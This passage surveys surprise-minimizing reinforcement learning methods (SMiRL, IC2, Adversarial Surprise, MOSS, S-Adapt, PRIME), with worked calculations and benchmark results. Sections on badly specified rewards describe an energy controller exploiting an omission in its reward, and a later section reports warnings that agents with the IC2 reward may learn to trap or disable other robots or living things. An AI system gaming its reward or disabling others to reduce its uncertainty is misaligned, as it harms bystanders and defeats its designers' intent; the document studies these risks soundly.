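In a second test the humanoid had to walk at 1 meter per second, with a task reward of exp(−1.5 v²), where v is the difference between its speed and the target. The robot gets 1 at the target speed and 0.22 standing still, with no penalty for falling. Adding SMiRL's reward raised the task reward and significantly reduced falls during training, which would matter a great deal for a real robot because it can break while it learns.

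A test outside the original group gave more mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization*, Chen (2020) tested whether a surprise penalty helps an agent on levels it has not trained on, using two games that generate new levels automatically. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used relative of TRPO. In BossFight, where the player dodges lasers and shoots at an enemy ship, the penalty raised scores on new levels throughout. In CoinRun, where the player runs across platforms to reach a coin, it lowered scores during training and made no clear difference on new levels.

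Chen suggests that avoiding lasers and searching for a coin are different kinds of objective. The camera probably matters too. In CoinRun, it stays centered on the player, so the whole background shifts whenever the player runs, and a model that scores each pixel keeps registering surprise as the player moves toward the coin. In BossFight, the background is nearly still, so most of the surprise comes from the ship and its lasers.

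Chen's version also fits the density model, which determines what counts as familiar, to recent batches of play that may contain many episodes, whereas SMiRL starts again with each episode. In a variant with an autoencoder, the CoinRun agent reached high training scores much faster but did no better on new levels, which Chen thinks may be due to overfitting. The study is small, covering only two games.

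### Pricing electricity in an office

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* applied the combined reward to a simulated office building. At each step, which lasts one day, the controller receives the grid's hourly electricity prices and sets its own for the office workers, who move some of their consumption to cheaper hours. The task reward depends on what the building pays for electricity. The SMiRL term models each hour's consumption with a separate Gaussian and rewards days on which consumption resembles that of earlier days.

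With a weight of about 0.12, the controller settled on its final policy after roughly 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 for plain PPO, and both reached the same task reward. Consumption also varied less from day to day. A weight of 0.01 made no noticeable difference, while weights of 0.25 and above did worse than leaving the term out, possibly because they discouraged the controller from trying new prices.

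The speed matters because the researchers wanted to run the controller in a real office. Even 50,000 days of simulated training would take about 137 years there, so the gain would have to carry over to training that starts in simulation and needs much less real data.

A weight on the surprise term that works in one task is a poor guide to the right weight for another. SMiRL's reward adds up the surprise of every feature, so its size depends on how many features the designer scores. The energy controller had one feature for each hour of the day, while Chen scored 4,096 pixels and used weights of 0.0001 in CoinRun and 0.000001 in BossFight. Chen also found that agents performed poorly when the surprise term dominated. For each new task, the designer has to find by trial and error how much predictability helps before it starts to hurt performance.

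### Imitation from example states

A SMiRL agent normally begins each episode with no states in its density model. If the designer adds example states beforehand, the agent is rewarded from the start for reaching similar ones. Berseth and colleagues tried this in Tetris with pictures of a box and a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble them. The method doesn't need a record of the actions that produced the examples, so it can be used when only a picture or video is available.

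The researchers also filled the walking robot's density model with eight example walks of 256 steps each. The robot then fell even less during training than it did with a SMiRL reward that started without examples.

Berseth and colleagues call this a rudimentary form of imitation. It is rudimentary because the density model keeps an average for each feature, so examples that differ can cancel out. If a designer seeds the Tetris model with a checkerboard and its reverse, every cell is full in half of the examples. Each of the 40 cells then contributes −ln 2 to the reward whether the agent fills it or not. Every board therefore gets a reward of −27.7 at the first step, and the two examples together give the agent no guidance.

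The model also ignores the order of states, so the robot learns from the example walks which postures and speeds are normal, but not what order they should come in. Including velocities in the state partly makes up for this, since a leg that is swinging forward at one moment will be further forward at the next.

### A guard against badly specified rewards

Designers often write rewards that leave out something they care about, and an agent may then score well in a way nobody wanted. Berseth and colleagues suggest for future work that a penalty for unusual states might discourage such behavior, since it is likely to look unusual. One advantage is that the designer would not need to foresee the particular loophole.

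The energy study offers an unintended test of sorts. The office workers responded to high prices by moving their consumption to the hours just before the expensive period. This reduced the building's bill, but if many buildings did the same, the grid would face a large new peak. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* acknowledges that the reward did not account for this risk and that the controller exploited the omission.

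SMiRL's term did not prevent this. By step 40,000, the controller with the extra term had begun moving consumption to the hours right next to the expensive period. By step 80,000 it had eliminated consumption during that period, which plain PPO did only at about step 120,000. The surprise penalty then kept the pattern steady from day to day. The researchers reply that the fault lies in the reward, which they could easily change to spread consumption over the cheap hours. This is a reasonable defense of the controller, but it means that a person had to notice the problem and correct the reward, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

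The counting model from the weather illustration shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent spends ten steps in one state, doing what its designer intended, and then finds a loophole. The SMiRL term gives its first step in the loophole a reward of ln(1/15) = −2.71, while another step in the original state would have received ln(11/15) = −0.31. So the SMiRL term initially discourages the loophole, as hoped.

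However, if the task reward for the loophole is high enough to keep the agent there for twenty steps, one more step of it earns −0.51, while going back to the intended behavior earns −1.16, so the penalty now favors staying in the loophole. An agent that learned the exploit in earlier episodes avoids even the initial penalty, because the density model starts each episode empty and every state is equally unfamiliar at the first step. SMiRL penalizes changes in behavior within an episode, so it penalizes a consistent exploit no more than any other consistent behavior.

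Seeding the model with trusted examples would help, because the agent would start with the designer's idea of normal. With 100 example steps of the intended behavior, the first step in the loophole earns a reward of −4.65, and the loophole takes 100 steps to become as familiar as the intended state. This protection wears off as the agent's own data dilute the examples, unless the designer stops updating the model. But a frozen model penalizes good behavior that the examples don't include.

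That weakness matters most when an agent is already in danger. *Of Mice and Machines*, a 2025 comparison of mice with reinforcement learning agents, suggests that penalizing all surprising transitions may discourage an agent from moving to safety. For example, a robot whose examples show only level floors might avoid a fire escape during a fire because the stairs would be surprising.

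## Rewarding stable beliefs when the agent cannot see everything

A Tetris agent sees the whole board, so it can keep the board familiar only by playing well. An agent with a camera sees only what is in front of it, so it can keep its view familiar by facing a blank wall. The dark room objection then applies even in an unstable environment, because the agent can avoid looking at what happens around it.

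In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues tried to solve this by scoring the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. A belief here is the agent's probability distribution over the world's hidden state, given what it has seen and done. An agent that turns away from a moving object stops seeing it change, but if the agent's beliefs are accurate, it becomes less sure where the object is. A reward for stable beliefs could therefore give the agent a reason to go back and stop the object. The researchers, who include Berseth, named their method IC2, short for Intrinsic Control via Information Capture.

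One example places an agent outdoors among trees, changing weather and a wandering goat. If the agent is rewarded only for making its next view predictable, it can go wherever the least is happening. If it is rewarded for being certain about the world, it has to find the goat and keep track of it, but it has no reason to prevent changes it can foresee. If it is rewarded for keeping its beliefs the same for a long time, it would find the goat, build a fence around it, and then build a house to keep out the weather.

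### What a quiet view says about the world

Under Friston's free-energy principle, an organism that keeps its sensations orderly also keeps the hidden states of its world orderly. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* gives two assumptions behind this claim. The mapping from hidden states to sensations must be a diffeomorphism, which is a smooth one-to-one mapping with a smooth inverse, so that each sensation has exactly one possible cause. Sensations must also be equally sensitive to their causes across all the states the organism encounters.

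The reason for both assumptions is clear from the formula for how entropy changes under such a mapping:

H(sensations) = H(hidden states) + E[log |det J|]

J is the matrix of derivatives of the mapping, and its determinant measures how much the senses stretch or shrink differences in the world. If that determinant is constant, the last term is also constant, so reducing the entropy of sensations reduces the entropy of hidden states by the same amount.

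Rhinehart and colleagues object that the first assumption fails for any real-world agent, since no agent can perceive everything around it. From inside a dark room, every arrangement of the objects outside looks the same, so the mapping has no inverse. The second assumption can also fail. By doubling its distance from a moving object, an agent can roughly halve the movement it sees without slowing the object.

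*The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) later examined how much the entropy of an agent's observations can differ from the entropy of the true states. It studied agents that maximize entropy in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard mathematical model of an agent that sees only part of the state. The gap can be as large as the logarithm of the number of states or of observations, whichever is greater. For example, if an object is equally likely to be in any of four cells and the agent sees the same blank wall wherever the object is, the observations have zero entropy and the object's position has 2 bits, the largest gap that four states allow. The gap is zero when the agent sees the full state.

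They also prove that

H(states) ≥ H(observations) − H(observations | states),

where the last term is the average randomness added by the sensors. With a noiseless camera, the states must be at least as varied as the view. This helps an agent that seeks variety, because it can't produce a varied view without varied states. It doesn't help an agent that minimizes surprise, because the inequality sets no upper limit on the entropy of the states behind a quiet view.

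### How the agent forms beliefs

The IC2 agent has to learn its own description of the world from images, using a latent state-space model. This is a group of neural networks that maintains a compressed description of the current situation, called the latent state, and predicts how it will change. In Rhinehart and colleagues' version, the latent state has 16 variables with 16 possible values each. At every step, one network predicts the probabilities of the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action. A second network then corrects these probabilities using the new image, and the result is the agent's belief.

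In a small enough world, an agent can use Bayes' rule to compute the correct belief exactly. Suppose an object jumps to a random one of four cells at every step. Before looking, the agent should give each cell a probability of 1/4. If it checks one cell and finds it empty, the probability of each of the other three rises to 1/3, and the entropy of its belief falls from 2 bits to 1.58. The learned model approximates this calculation for scenes too complicated to compute exactly. When an object is out of view, the image contains little information about it, so the belief depends mostly on the prediction.

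Training adjusts the model to reconstruct the images and to keep its predictions close to its corrected beliefs. The rewards of the agent's policies do not affect this training. The researchers separated the two for simplicity, but the separation also prevents training from raising the reward by making the beliefs steadier than the evidence justifies.

The model can still fail by never learning that an object exists. An object missing from the model adds nothing to the uncertainty of the agent's beliefs, so the agent has no reason to look for it or control it. An agent that starts out standing still would collect few images of moving objects, so its model would have little data from which to learn about them.

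For this reason, a separate exploration policy helps gather data for the model. The program keeps seven versions of the prediction network and rewards the exploration policy for reaching situations where their predictions differ. In principle this avoids the noisy television problem, because the versions' predictions about a random event stop differing once they have all learned the same probabilities for it.

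In each round of training, the exploration policy and the control policy each run for 20 episodes, and the model learns from both sets. PPO then updates each policy using only its own episodes. The exploration policy's episodes therefore help the control policy only indirectly, by training a model that represents more of the world. The control policy also receives the current belief as its input, so it can act on earlier observations.

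### Four ways to reward a belief

Each reward in the table uses the current belief qₜ. Two of them compare it with q̄, the average of the agent's beliefs so far in the episode. This average takes the place of SMiRL's density model.

| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Niche creation | E[log q̄(z)], with z drawn from qₜ | Being certain of something that past beliefs also made likely |
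| Certainty | −H(qₜ) | Knowing the current latent state |
| State information gain | KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ) | Learning a lot from the latest image |
| IC2 | −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄) | Having a current belief that matches the average |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and pₜ is the model's prediction before the latest image arrived. Niche creation effectively applies SMiRL to beliefs, using latent states sampled from the belief instead of observed states.

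An agent can gain information and still end up less certain than if it had done nothing. For example, if it sets off an event with eight equally likely outcomes and its observations then narrow them down to two, it has gained 2 bits of information but is still 1 bit short of certainty. If it had done nothing, it would have gained no information and stayed certain.

Expanding the IC2 formula gives the niche creation reward plus the entropy of the current belief. IC2 therefore rewards the agent for being uncertain. Rhinehart and colleagues intended this to encourage the agent to explore and perhaps find a broader niche.

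The object that jumps among four cells can illustrate how the rewards differ. Suppose the agent can hide where it never sees the object, watch it at every step, or freeze it in one cell. If the agent hides, its belief and its average belief both give each cell 1/4. If it watches, it is certain at every step, but its average belief spreads over the four cells. If it freezes the object, its belief and eventually its average both settle on one cell. With accurate beliefs, the long-run rewards in bits per step are:

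| Reward | Hide | Watch | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Certainty | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| State information gain | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Only niche creation makes freezing the single best choice. IC2 rewards hiding as much as freezing, because its bonus for uncertainty exactly cancels the penalty for not knowing where the object is.

In an episode of limited length, IC2 even rewards hiding more than finding and freezing the object. If an agent knows nothing about the object for four steps and then finds and freezes it, its average belief at the fifth step, including the current one, gives the object's cell a probability of only 0.4. The IC2 reward for that step is log₂ 0.4 = −1.32. The penalty shrinks as the average approaches the current belief, but over 100 steps it adds up to −15.3. An agent that hides for all 100 steps scores 0, the highest possible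 total. Under niche creation, freezing scores much higher than hiding, at −23.3 compared with −200.

The comparison changes if the object moves predictably. Suppose it goes around the four cells in a fixed cycle and the agent has seen it once. The agent knows where the object is even while hiding, so its belief changes at every step and its average belief spreads over all four cells. The IC2 reward is now −2 for hiding or watching and 0 for freezing. The certainty and information gain rewards are 0 for all three, since the agent always knows where the object is and has nothing left to learn. Under the IC2 formula, the agent therefore has a stronger reason to stop an object it can predict than one it can't.

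A similar problem occurs in agents that seek variety. In *How to Explore with Belief*, Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024) consider a rescue robot that should search as much ground as possible but cannot observe its own position. Rewarding varied observations could lead it to stand still and swivel its camera, so they instead reward varied positions, drawn from the robot's belief about where it is. But this also rewards uncertainty, because an uncertain belief produces varied positions even if the robot has hardly moved. They call this the hallucination problem and address it by penalizing the entropy of the belief.

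Adding the certainty reward with weight λ would also break IC2's tie. The long-run rewards become −2λ for hiding, −2 for watching and 0 for freezing, so any positive λ makes freezing the best choice. At λ = 1 the uncertainty bonus disappears, leaving the niche creation reward. Rhinehart and colleagues tested IC2 (λ = 0) and niche creation (λ = 1), but no weights in between.

### Three environments with hidden movement

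Rhinehart and colleagues trained agents in environments where things move outside the agent's view and the agent is able to stop them.

TwoRoom is a grid with an empty room on the left and a busy room on the right. Particles move around the busy room until the agent tags them, which stops them permanently. The small version has 5 by 5 cells and two particles, and the agent sees the 3 by 3 area around it. The large version has 15 by 15 cells, five particles and a 5 by 5 view. The agent can rarely see all the particles at once, so tagging them is a better way to keep track of them than watching them.

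In DefendTheCenter, a Doom scenario, the agent stands in the middle of a circular arena while monsters approach. It can turn left, turn right or shoot. In OneRoomCapture3D, the agent shares a large room with a bouncing box. It can freeze the box from close by or trap it against a wall by standing next to it.

The researchers trained each agent for 5 million steps with three random seeds, then ran 50 episodes per seed. They compared the belief-based rewards with SMiRL applied to the images and with a reward for empowerment, which is an agent's degree of influence over what it will observe. They also tested the sum of niche creation and information gain as a reward.

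The comparison included an agent that acted at random and an "oracle" that had information the other agents did not. In TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D, the oracle was a script that went to the nearest moving object and froze it. In Doom, it was a network trained on the game's real reward.

The table gives the average share of objects stopped or captured, followed by the share visible to the agent. For Doom, it gives the number of monsters killed per episode.

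| Agent | Small TwoRoom | Large TwoRoom | 3D box | Doom kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% / 66% | 58% / 46% | 73% / 67% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92% / 94% | 67% / 50% | 84% / 88% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% / 46% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 1% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 29% / 16% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% / 55% | 26% / 23% | 57% / 54% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on images | 25% / 27% | 11% / 9% | 46% / 20% | 7.6 |
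| Empowerment | 0% / 46% | 0% / 0% | 49% / 22% | 16.2 |
| Random | 61% / 28% | 27% / 14% | 54% / 16% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% / 91% | 89% / 46% | 95% / 96% | 28.0 |

The IC2 agent learned to find moving things and stop them without any task reward. It came close to the oracle in the small TwoRoom and matched it in Doom, where it usually turned in one direction and shot the monsters as they came into view. It did less well in the large TwoRoom, where it stopped 58% of the particles on average, but the entropy of their positions was 3.13, much nearer to the random agent's 3.40 than to the oracle's 1.02.

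The random agent scores surprisingly high because the room is only 5 by 5 cells, so an agent that often presses the tag button will soon hit both particles. The box counts as captured 54% of the time under the random agent, so IC2's 73% in that environment is a gain of only 19 percentage points.

### Hiding and watching

Rhinehart and colleagues report that the SMiRL agent tended to hide from moving objects and, in TwoRoom, spent much of its time in the empty room. It stopped fewer objects than the random agent in all the environments. But it saw the particles about as often as the random agent in the small TwoRoom, and it saw the box slightly more often. It saw noticeably less only in the large TwoRoom, at 9% compared with 14% for the random agent. The results are strong evidence that rewarding an agent for predictable images doesn't teach it to control what it can't see, and weaker evidence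 that it teaches the agent to avoid looking.

The information-gain agents behaved as expected from the calculation. In the small TwoRoom, the agent kept particles in view more than half the time and stopped none of them. In Doom, it turned until a monster was close, then swung its view back and forth around it, killing almost nothing. Much like the noisy television, a monster that moves at random supplies new information for as long as the agent watches.

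In the four-cell illustration, the sum of niche creation and information gain is −2 for hiding and 0 for either watching or freezing, so the agent has no reason to prefer watching to freezing or the reverse. Consistent with this, the trained agents did some of each. In TwoRoom they stopped most of the particles. In the 3D room they tended to pin the box against the wall without freezing it, so it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. The researchers suspect that the remaining movement gave the agent extra information gain. In Doom, the agent watched the monsters and killed none, although the paper's summary of results says this reward led to a high degree of control in every environment.

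Agents trained with the niche creation and certainty rewards did not behave as expected. When an agent's beliefs are accurate, neither reward is ever higher for hiding than for watching. But in the large TwoRoom, both agents saw the particles 0% of the time, compared with 14% for a random agent, so they had apparently learned to stay away. In the 3D room, the niche creation agent had the box in view only 1% of the time. In Doom, where it could not choose to do nothing, it shot the monsters visible at the start and then turned left and right over the area it had just cleared.

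One possible reason is that the agents' beliefs were inaccurate. If a model gradually stops representing a particle that is out of sight, its beliefs will be steadier than they should be while the agent is in the empty room, and the agent will get as much reward for hiding as for freezing. Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by how well such models represent beliefs. Moving the reward from observations to beliefs therefore solves the dark room problem only if the model keeps representing what is outside the room.

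### Why the IC2 agent did not hide

According to the calculation, an IC2 agent has no reason to freeze a randomly jumping object rather than hide from it, yet IC2 produced the most consistent control. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute this to IC2's bonus for uncertainty, which they think led the agent to seek out surprising monsters more often than the niche creation agent did.

How the objects move may also matter. The box and the particles bounce off walls, so an agent that has just seen one can probably predict where it will go next. The agent's belief about the object's position would then keep changing after it looked away, which IC2 penalizes. This is closer to the case of the object that moves in a cycle, which IC2 rewards the agent for freezing. In Doom, the agent has to turn or shoot at every step, so it has no quiet place to stay.

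The researchers also plotted the rewards during three sample episodes with the box. When the agent only looked at the box, the IC2 reward stayed relatively low. When it moved in to trap the box, the reward fell during the approach and rose once the box was stuck, so trapping is worthwhile only if the episode is long enough, as with the shelter. Freezing the box earned a high reward. None of the episodes shows the agent hiding, so they don't test whether the reward itself favors control over hiding. With only three seeds per method, it is also hard to know how often training would end with the agent in the empty room.

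### Maxwell's demon and the risk to others

Rhinehart and colleagues compare their agent to Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment in physics. A demon opens and closes a door between two compartments of a container to gather gas molecules on one side. The gas becomes less disordered and could do work, such as pushing a piston as it spreads out again. This appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics until one accounts for the information the demon must process to decide when to open the door. The researchers note that their version is closer to a related thought experiment called Szilard's engine, because Maxwell's original demon sorted molecules by speed.

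The analogy explains why gathering information and gaining control might go together. The demon has to know where a molecule is before it can confine it, and it would have no reason to act if it didn't know the molecules existed. The researchers describe the connection as informal, and it is loose in at least one respect. Gas on one side of a container can still push a piston, but a tagged particle in TwoRoom never moves again, so stabilizing the world gives the agent nothing it could use later.

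The same reward could be dangerous outside a simulation. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with this reward in one place would probably each learn to trap or disable the others to remove uncertainty about them. An agent deployed without safeguards among living things might likewise learn to trap or destroy them. The warning excludes cases where the agent estimates that cooperating would better reduce its future uncertainty.

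None of the experiments included another learning agent or anything alive, so the warning is based on how the reward is defined. The reward has no term that distinguishes a bouncing box from an animal, and the researchers' example of a fence around a goat involves confining a living thing.

The exception for cooperation may be narrower than it sounds. Suppose a second robot patrols four cells on a fixed, predictable route. The certainty reward would give the agent no reason to interfere. Under niche creation or IC2, however, the patrolling robot lowers the agent's reward by 2 bits per step in the long run, while a disabled robot would not lower it at all. The agent would do better to leave the robot alone only if the robot raised the reward by more than 2 bits per step in some other way. Under niche creation, the robot could do this by freezing two randomly jumping objects that the agent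 could not reach, which would raise the reward by 4 bits per step. Under IC2, freezing them would not raise the reward, because objects that jump at random out of sight do not lower it.

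## Agents built to explore quiet worlds and settle noisy ones

Rewarding stable beliefs gives an agent a reason to deal with movement it can't see, but still no reason to act in a world where nothing moves. Hugessen and colleagues showed how much the world matters by training agents with opposite rewards in the same games, using five random seeds for each agent. Their surprise minimizer received SMiRL's reward, log p(s), and their surprise maximizer received its negative.

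In the Maze environment, the agent walks through a static grid with one goal. Only the agent's position changes, so the surprise minimizer learned to stand still. The surprise maximizer learned to reach the goal consistently, because walking took it to cells it had not yet visited in that episode.

The result was reversed on maps with butterflies. The minimizer learned to catch them, since each catch removes a source of random movement, and the maximizer learned to leave them alone. The contrast is clear only on the large 32 by 32 map, because on a 10 by 10 map even an agent acting at random caught most of the butterflies.

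A surprise minimizer needs disorder that its actions can reduce, so constant movement around it is not enough to make it act. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player has to cross lanes of traffic, the minimizer scored zero, while the surprise maximizer learned to cross. The minimizer probably failed because it can't stop the cars, so the only surprise it can avoid is what its own movement causes.

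When a designer doesn't know what kind of world an agent will face, adding the rewards for seeking and minimizing surprise fails if both use the same measure of surprise. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that the two rewards then cancel. For example, three parts of log p and two parts of −log p leave one part of log p, which is plain surprise minimization. Berseth and colleagues avoided this cancellation when they combined SMiRL with ICM, because those two rewards come from different models. Other researchers have kept the two goals separate.

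### Two policies in one body

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, gave the goals to two policies that take turns controlling the same agent. The Explore policy acts for a set number of steps, then the Control policy acts, and they alternate until the episode ends. The Control policy's reward is the log probability of each observation under a density model like SMiRL's. The Explore policy receives the Control policy's total with its sign reversed, so each policy gains what the other loses:

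max over π_E, min over π_C: E[Σ −log p(oₜ)]

Here π_E is the Explore policy, π_C is the Control policy, and the sum covers only the Control policy's turn. The Explore policy gets no reward for surprising observations during its own turn. It is rewarded only for leaving the agent somewhere the Control policy can't make predictable in time. In practice, the researchers counted only the second half of each Control turn, so that the Control policy could allow some surprise at first.

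The restriction matters because an agent that simply seeks varied observations gets drawn to noise, as in the noisy television problem. Fickinger and colleagues calculate how strong the attraction is in a setting where no two states can produce the same observation. The entropy of the observations is then the entropy of the states the agent visits plus the average randomness of the observations within each state. If the agent can divide its time among the states however it likes, it gets the highest total by giving state i the share

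exp(hᵢ) / Σ exp(hⱼ),

where hᵢ is the entropy of the observations in state i, measured in nats.

Suppose there are four rooms, three of them dark and one with a light that randomly takes one of six colors. Each dark room has a weight of exp(0) = 1 and the flashing room has a weight of exp(ln 6) = 6, so the agent should spend 6/9, or 67%, of its time in the flashing room. A second light raises that share to 36/39, or 92%, and a third raises it to 99%. Each extra light multiplies the room's weight by six, so the preference for noise grows exponentially with the number of lights.

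Fickinger and colleagues prove that their game escapes this trap under certain conditions. They define a dark room as a state whose observations have the lowest entropy, and they assume that the Control policy can always reach one with certainty in exactly one turn. Every Control turn then ends in a dark room, so noise no longer affects the outcome. The Explore policy can raise the entropy only by varying which dark room the agent ends up in, so it moves the agent around the map.

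The theorem guarantees that the agent visits some state within one turn's travel of every other state. This guarantee is weak on a small map. If a single dark room lies within one turn of everywhere, an agent that returns to it every time satisfies the guarantee.

In experiments on a grid with four rooms, some dark and some with flashing lights, the agent visited all the rooms during training and significantly more rooms per episode than the other agents. The lights distracted the novelty-seeking RND agent, while the SMiRL agent stayed in dark rooms or turned to face a wall.

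In another test, the competition produced a skill in stages. The agent started in a noisy room with an open door to a dark one. In each episode, the Control policy acted for 32 steps, then the Explore policy for 32, then the Control policy for 32 more. The Control policy first learned to find the door and go into the dark room. The Explore policy then learned to go back to the noisy room and stop at the point farthest from the door, which left the Control policy too little time to return. Finally, the Control policy learned to lock the door during its first turn.

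Fickinger and colleagues also trained agents in four Atari games and in Doom without giving them the score, then measured how well they played. The two-policy agent did best in Doom and in three of the Atari games. The figure captions list five random seeds, but according to the appendix, the researchers ran six and compared the best three. The scores therefore show what the method can achieve more than how it usually performs. Hugessen and colleagues suspect that typical runs are less reliable, because training two opposing policies tends to be unstable.

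Freeway was the exception among the Atari games, with SMiRL beating every other agent. This conflicts with the score of zero that Hugessen and colleagues report for their surprise minimizer. Fickinger and colleagues attribute SMiRL's success to the game being predictable when no car hits the player. But standing still also avoids the cars, so this doesn't explain why their agent crossed. The studies used different learning algorithms and image preprocessing, and selecting the best seeds may have contributed to the difference in results.

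### Two modes in one network

The two policies in Adversarial Surprise share neither parameters nor data, so each must learn about the world separately. Zhao and colleagues' method, Mixture of Surprises (MOSS), instead trains a single network that works in two modes. Along with the state, the network receives a list of 64 random numbers that selects a behavior, called a skill. Numbers between 0 and 1 select skills that maximize surprise, and numbers between −1 and 0 select skills that minimize it. The agent maximizes surprise for the first half of every episode and minimizes it for the second half.

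The reward comes from the distance between the agent's latest transition and similar ones:

r = ± log(1 + average distance to the nearest neighbors)

A transition here is a pair of consecutive states, and the sign is positive in the maximizing mode. The program searches for neighbors in a random batch of the agent's stored experience, so what counts as familiar carries over from one episode to the next, unlike in SMiRL.

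Zhao and colleagues tested MOSS on 12 tasks for a walking robot, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, with 12 random seeds. Each agent trained for 2 million steps without a task and then for 100,000 steps with a task reward. MOSS scored 6% higher overall than the runner-up, CIC, which differs only in always maximizing surprise. The gain came mainly from the four-legged robot, which scored 635 on walking with MOSS and 460 with CIC. The two Adversarial Surprise policies scored 353 and 337 on the same task.

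The benefit of minimizing surprise is odd, because nothing in these robot worlds moves unless the robot moves it. The minimizing skills were also poor on their own. Before any training on the task, they scored 110 at keeping the four-legged robot standing, while the maximizing skills scored 767. On the walking robot, giving the maximizing mode 60% of each episode instead of half raised the running score from 531 to 599. Minimizing surprise may help by training the network to return to ordinary postures, but the experiments don't test this.

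Some of the evidence does involve disorder. When the researchers randomly disturbed the walking robot's actions, CIC's scores fell while MOSS's hardly changed. In Doom, MOSS beat an agent that only minimized surprise, 510 to 462 in DefendTheLine and 63,497 to 51,793 in TakeCover. The published Doom scores don't include an agent that only maximized surprise, so we can't tell from them how much the minimizing mode contributed.

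The main weakness of MOSS is its fixed schedule. The agent switches to minimizing surprise halfway through every episode, whether or not it has found anything to calm down. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that switches modes when the network's value estimates become more uncertain. This version raised the four-legged robot's walking score from 635 to 758 but lowered its standing score from 911 to 869, and its switching threshold needed tuning.

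### Choosing a direction for each episode

Hugessen and colleagues wanted the agent to find out for itself which direction suits its world. Before each episode, a program called a multi-armed bandit decides whether their agent, S-Adapt, will minimize or maximize surprise. The bandit tracks the average payoff of each direction and picks the better one most of the time, with a bonus for whichever it has tried less. The payoff is

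|H − H_random| / H_random,

where H is the entropy of the density model at the end of the episode and H_random is the average for an agent that acts at random.

The payoff rewards control whether it raises or lowers entropy, since an agent whose entropy ends up far from the random agent's must be controlling something. This payoff resembles the entropy gap that Berseth and colleagues measured, but S-Adapt makes the comparison during training and acts on the result.

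In most of the test games, S-Adapt chose between maximizing and minimizing surprise in a way that led to good play. It settled on maximizing surprise in the maze and minimizing it in Tetris and on the large Butterflies map, where it caught more than half of the butterflies. In Tetris, S-Adapt and the surprise minimizer learned better than an agent whose only task reward was a penalty for losing. In the Atari version of Freeway, S-Adapt came second, behind the agent trained on the score and slightly ahead of the surprise maximizer.

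S-Adapt chose badly when Hugessen and colleagues filled the large map with butterflies. At high densities, a random agent catches many butterflies just by bumping into them, so avoiding butterflies changes the entropy much more than catching the rest does. S-Adapt therefore learned to avoid them. At intermediate densities, it kept switching between catching and avoiding them. It settled on catching them only when they were very sparse.

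To see how the payoff produces this, suppose an episode ends with an entropy of 8 if the agent catches the butterflies and 22 if it avoids them (both numbers are made up). On a sparse map where random play gives 20, catching gives a payoff of 0.6 and avoiding gives 0.1. On a dense map where random play gives 9, catching gives 0.11 and avoiding gives 1.44. The formula is also biased toward disorder. When the density model counts objects in cells, entropy can't fall below zero, so the payoff for reducing it can't exceed 1, while the payoff for raising it can.

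S-Adapt made the right choice on the dense map by its own standard, since avoiding butterflies gave it more control over the entropy, but its payoff doesn't measure whether that control is useful. In simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, a random agent produced similar entropy to an agent trained on the score, so a change in entropy was a poor guide to skill. S-Adapt also chooses only once per episode whether to increase or decrease surprise, so it would not suit a building with a quiet wing to explore and a noisy one to calm.

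### Separating what can be learned from what cannot

Furutanpey and Dustdar proposed a way to do without switching in July 2026. Their method, PRIME, rewards the agent for learning how the world works and penalizes it for randomness that learning can't remove. For taking action a in state s, the reward is

U(s, a) = I(w; s′) − λ E[H(s′ | w)]

Here w stands for the unknown rules of the world and s′ for the next state. The first term is the information the agent expects the next state to give about the rules. The second is a weight λ times the entropy that would remain even if the agent knew the rules. The information and the unweighted entropy add up to the total surprise the agent expects.

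Imagine an agent facing a lever that either always opens a door or never does, with equal probability, and a button that it already knows will flip a fair coin. With λ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the rewards in bits are:

| Action | Expected surprise | Part that learning can remove | PRIME reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the lever for the first time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pressing the coin button | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
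| Pulling the lever again | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither a reward nor a penalty for raw surprise distinguishes the lever from the coin. PRIME leads the agent to the lever first. Once the agent has nothing left to learn, the penalty for surprise gives it a reason to avoid the coin. It would also have a reason to disable something that kept flipping coins on its own, since every future flip would reduce its reward. In theory, an agent with this reward explores an unfamiliar place until it has learned how the place works, then starts making it more predictable.

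PRIME estimates these quantities instead of calculating them exactly. In the tests, the program counted how often the agent had taken each action for each combination of position and number of butterflies left, and gave a bonus that shrank as the count grew. It estimated randomness from how much the next states varied. It also reduced the penalty if the next four steps seemed likely to lead somewhere unfamiliar.

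The tests used 10 by 10 versions of Butterflies and Maze, with 15 random seeds and the same settings in both. Disagreement, one of the comparison agents, earns reward where five separately trained networks make different predictions. The table gives the average number of butterflies caught, out of six, and the highest rate of reaching the maze's goal over any 20 consecutive episodes.

| Agent | Butterflies caught | Best success rate in the maze |
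|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Random walker | 2.29 | 0% |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME did well in both games with a single reward, but so did RND, which rewards novelty and has no term for calming the environment. PRIME caught slightly more butterflies, and RND did better in the maze. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that the penalty for randomness is necessary.

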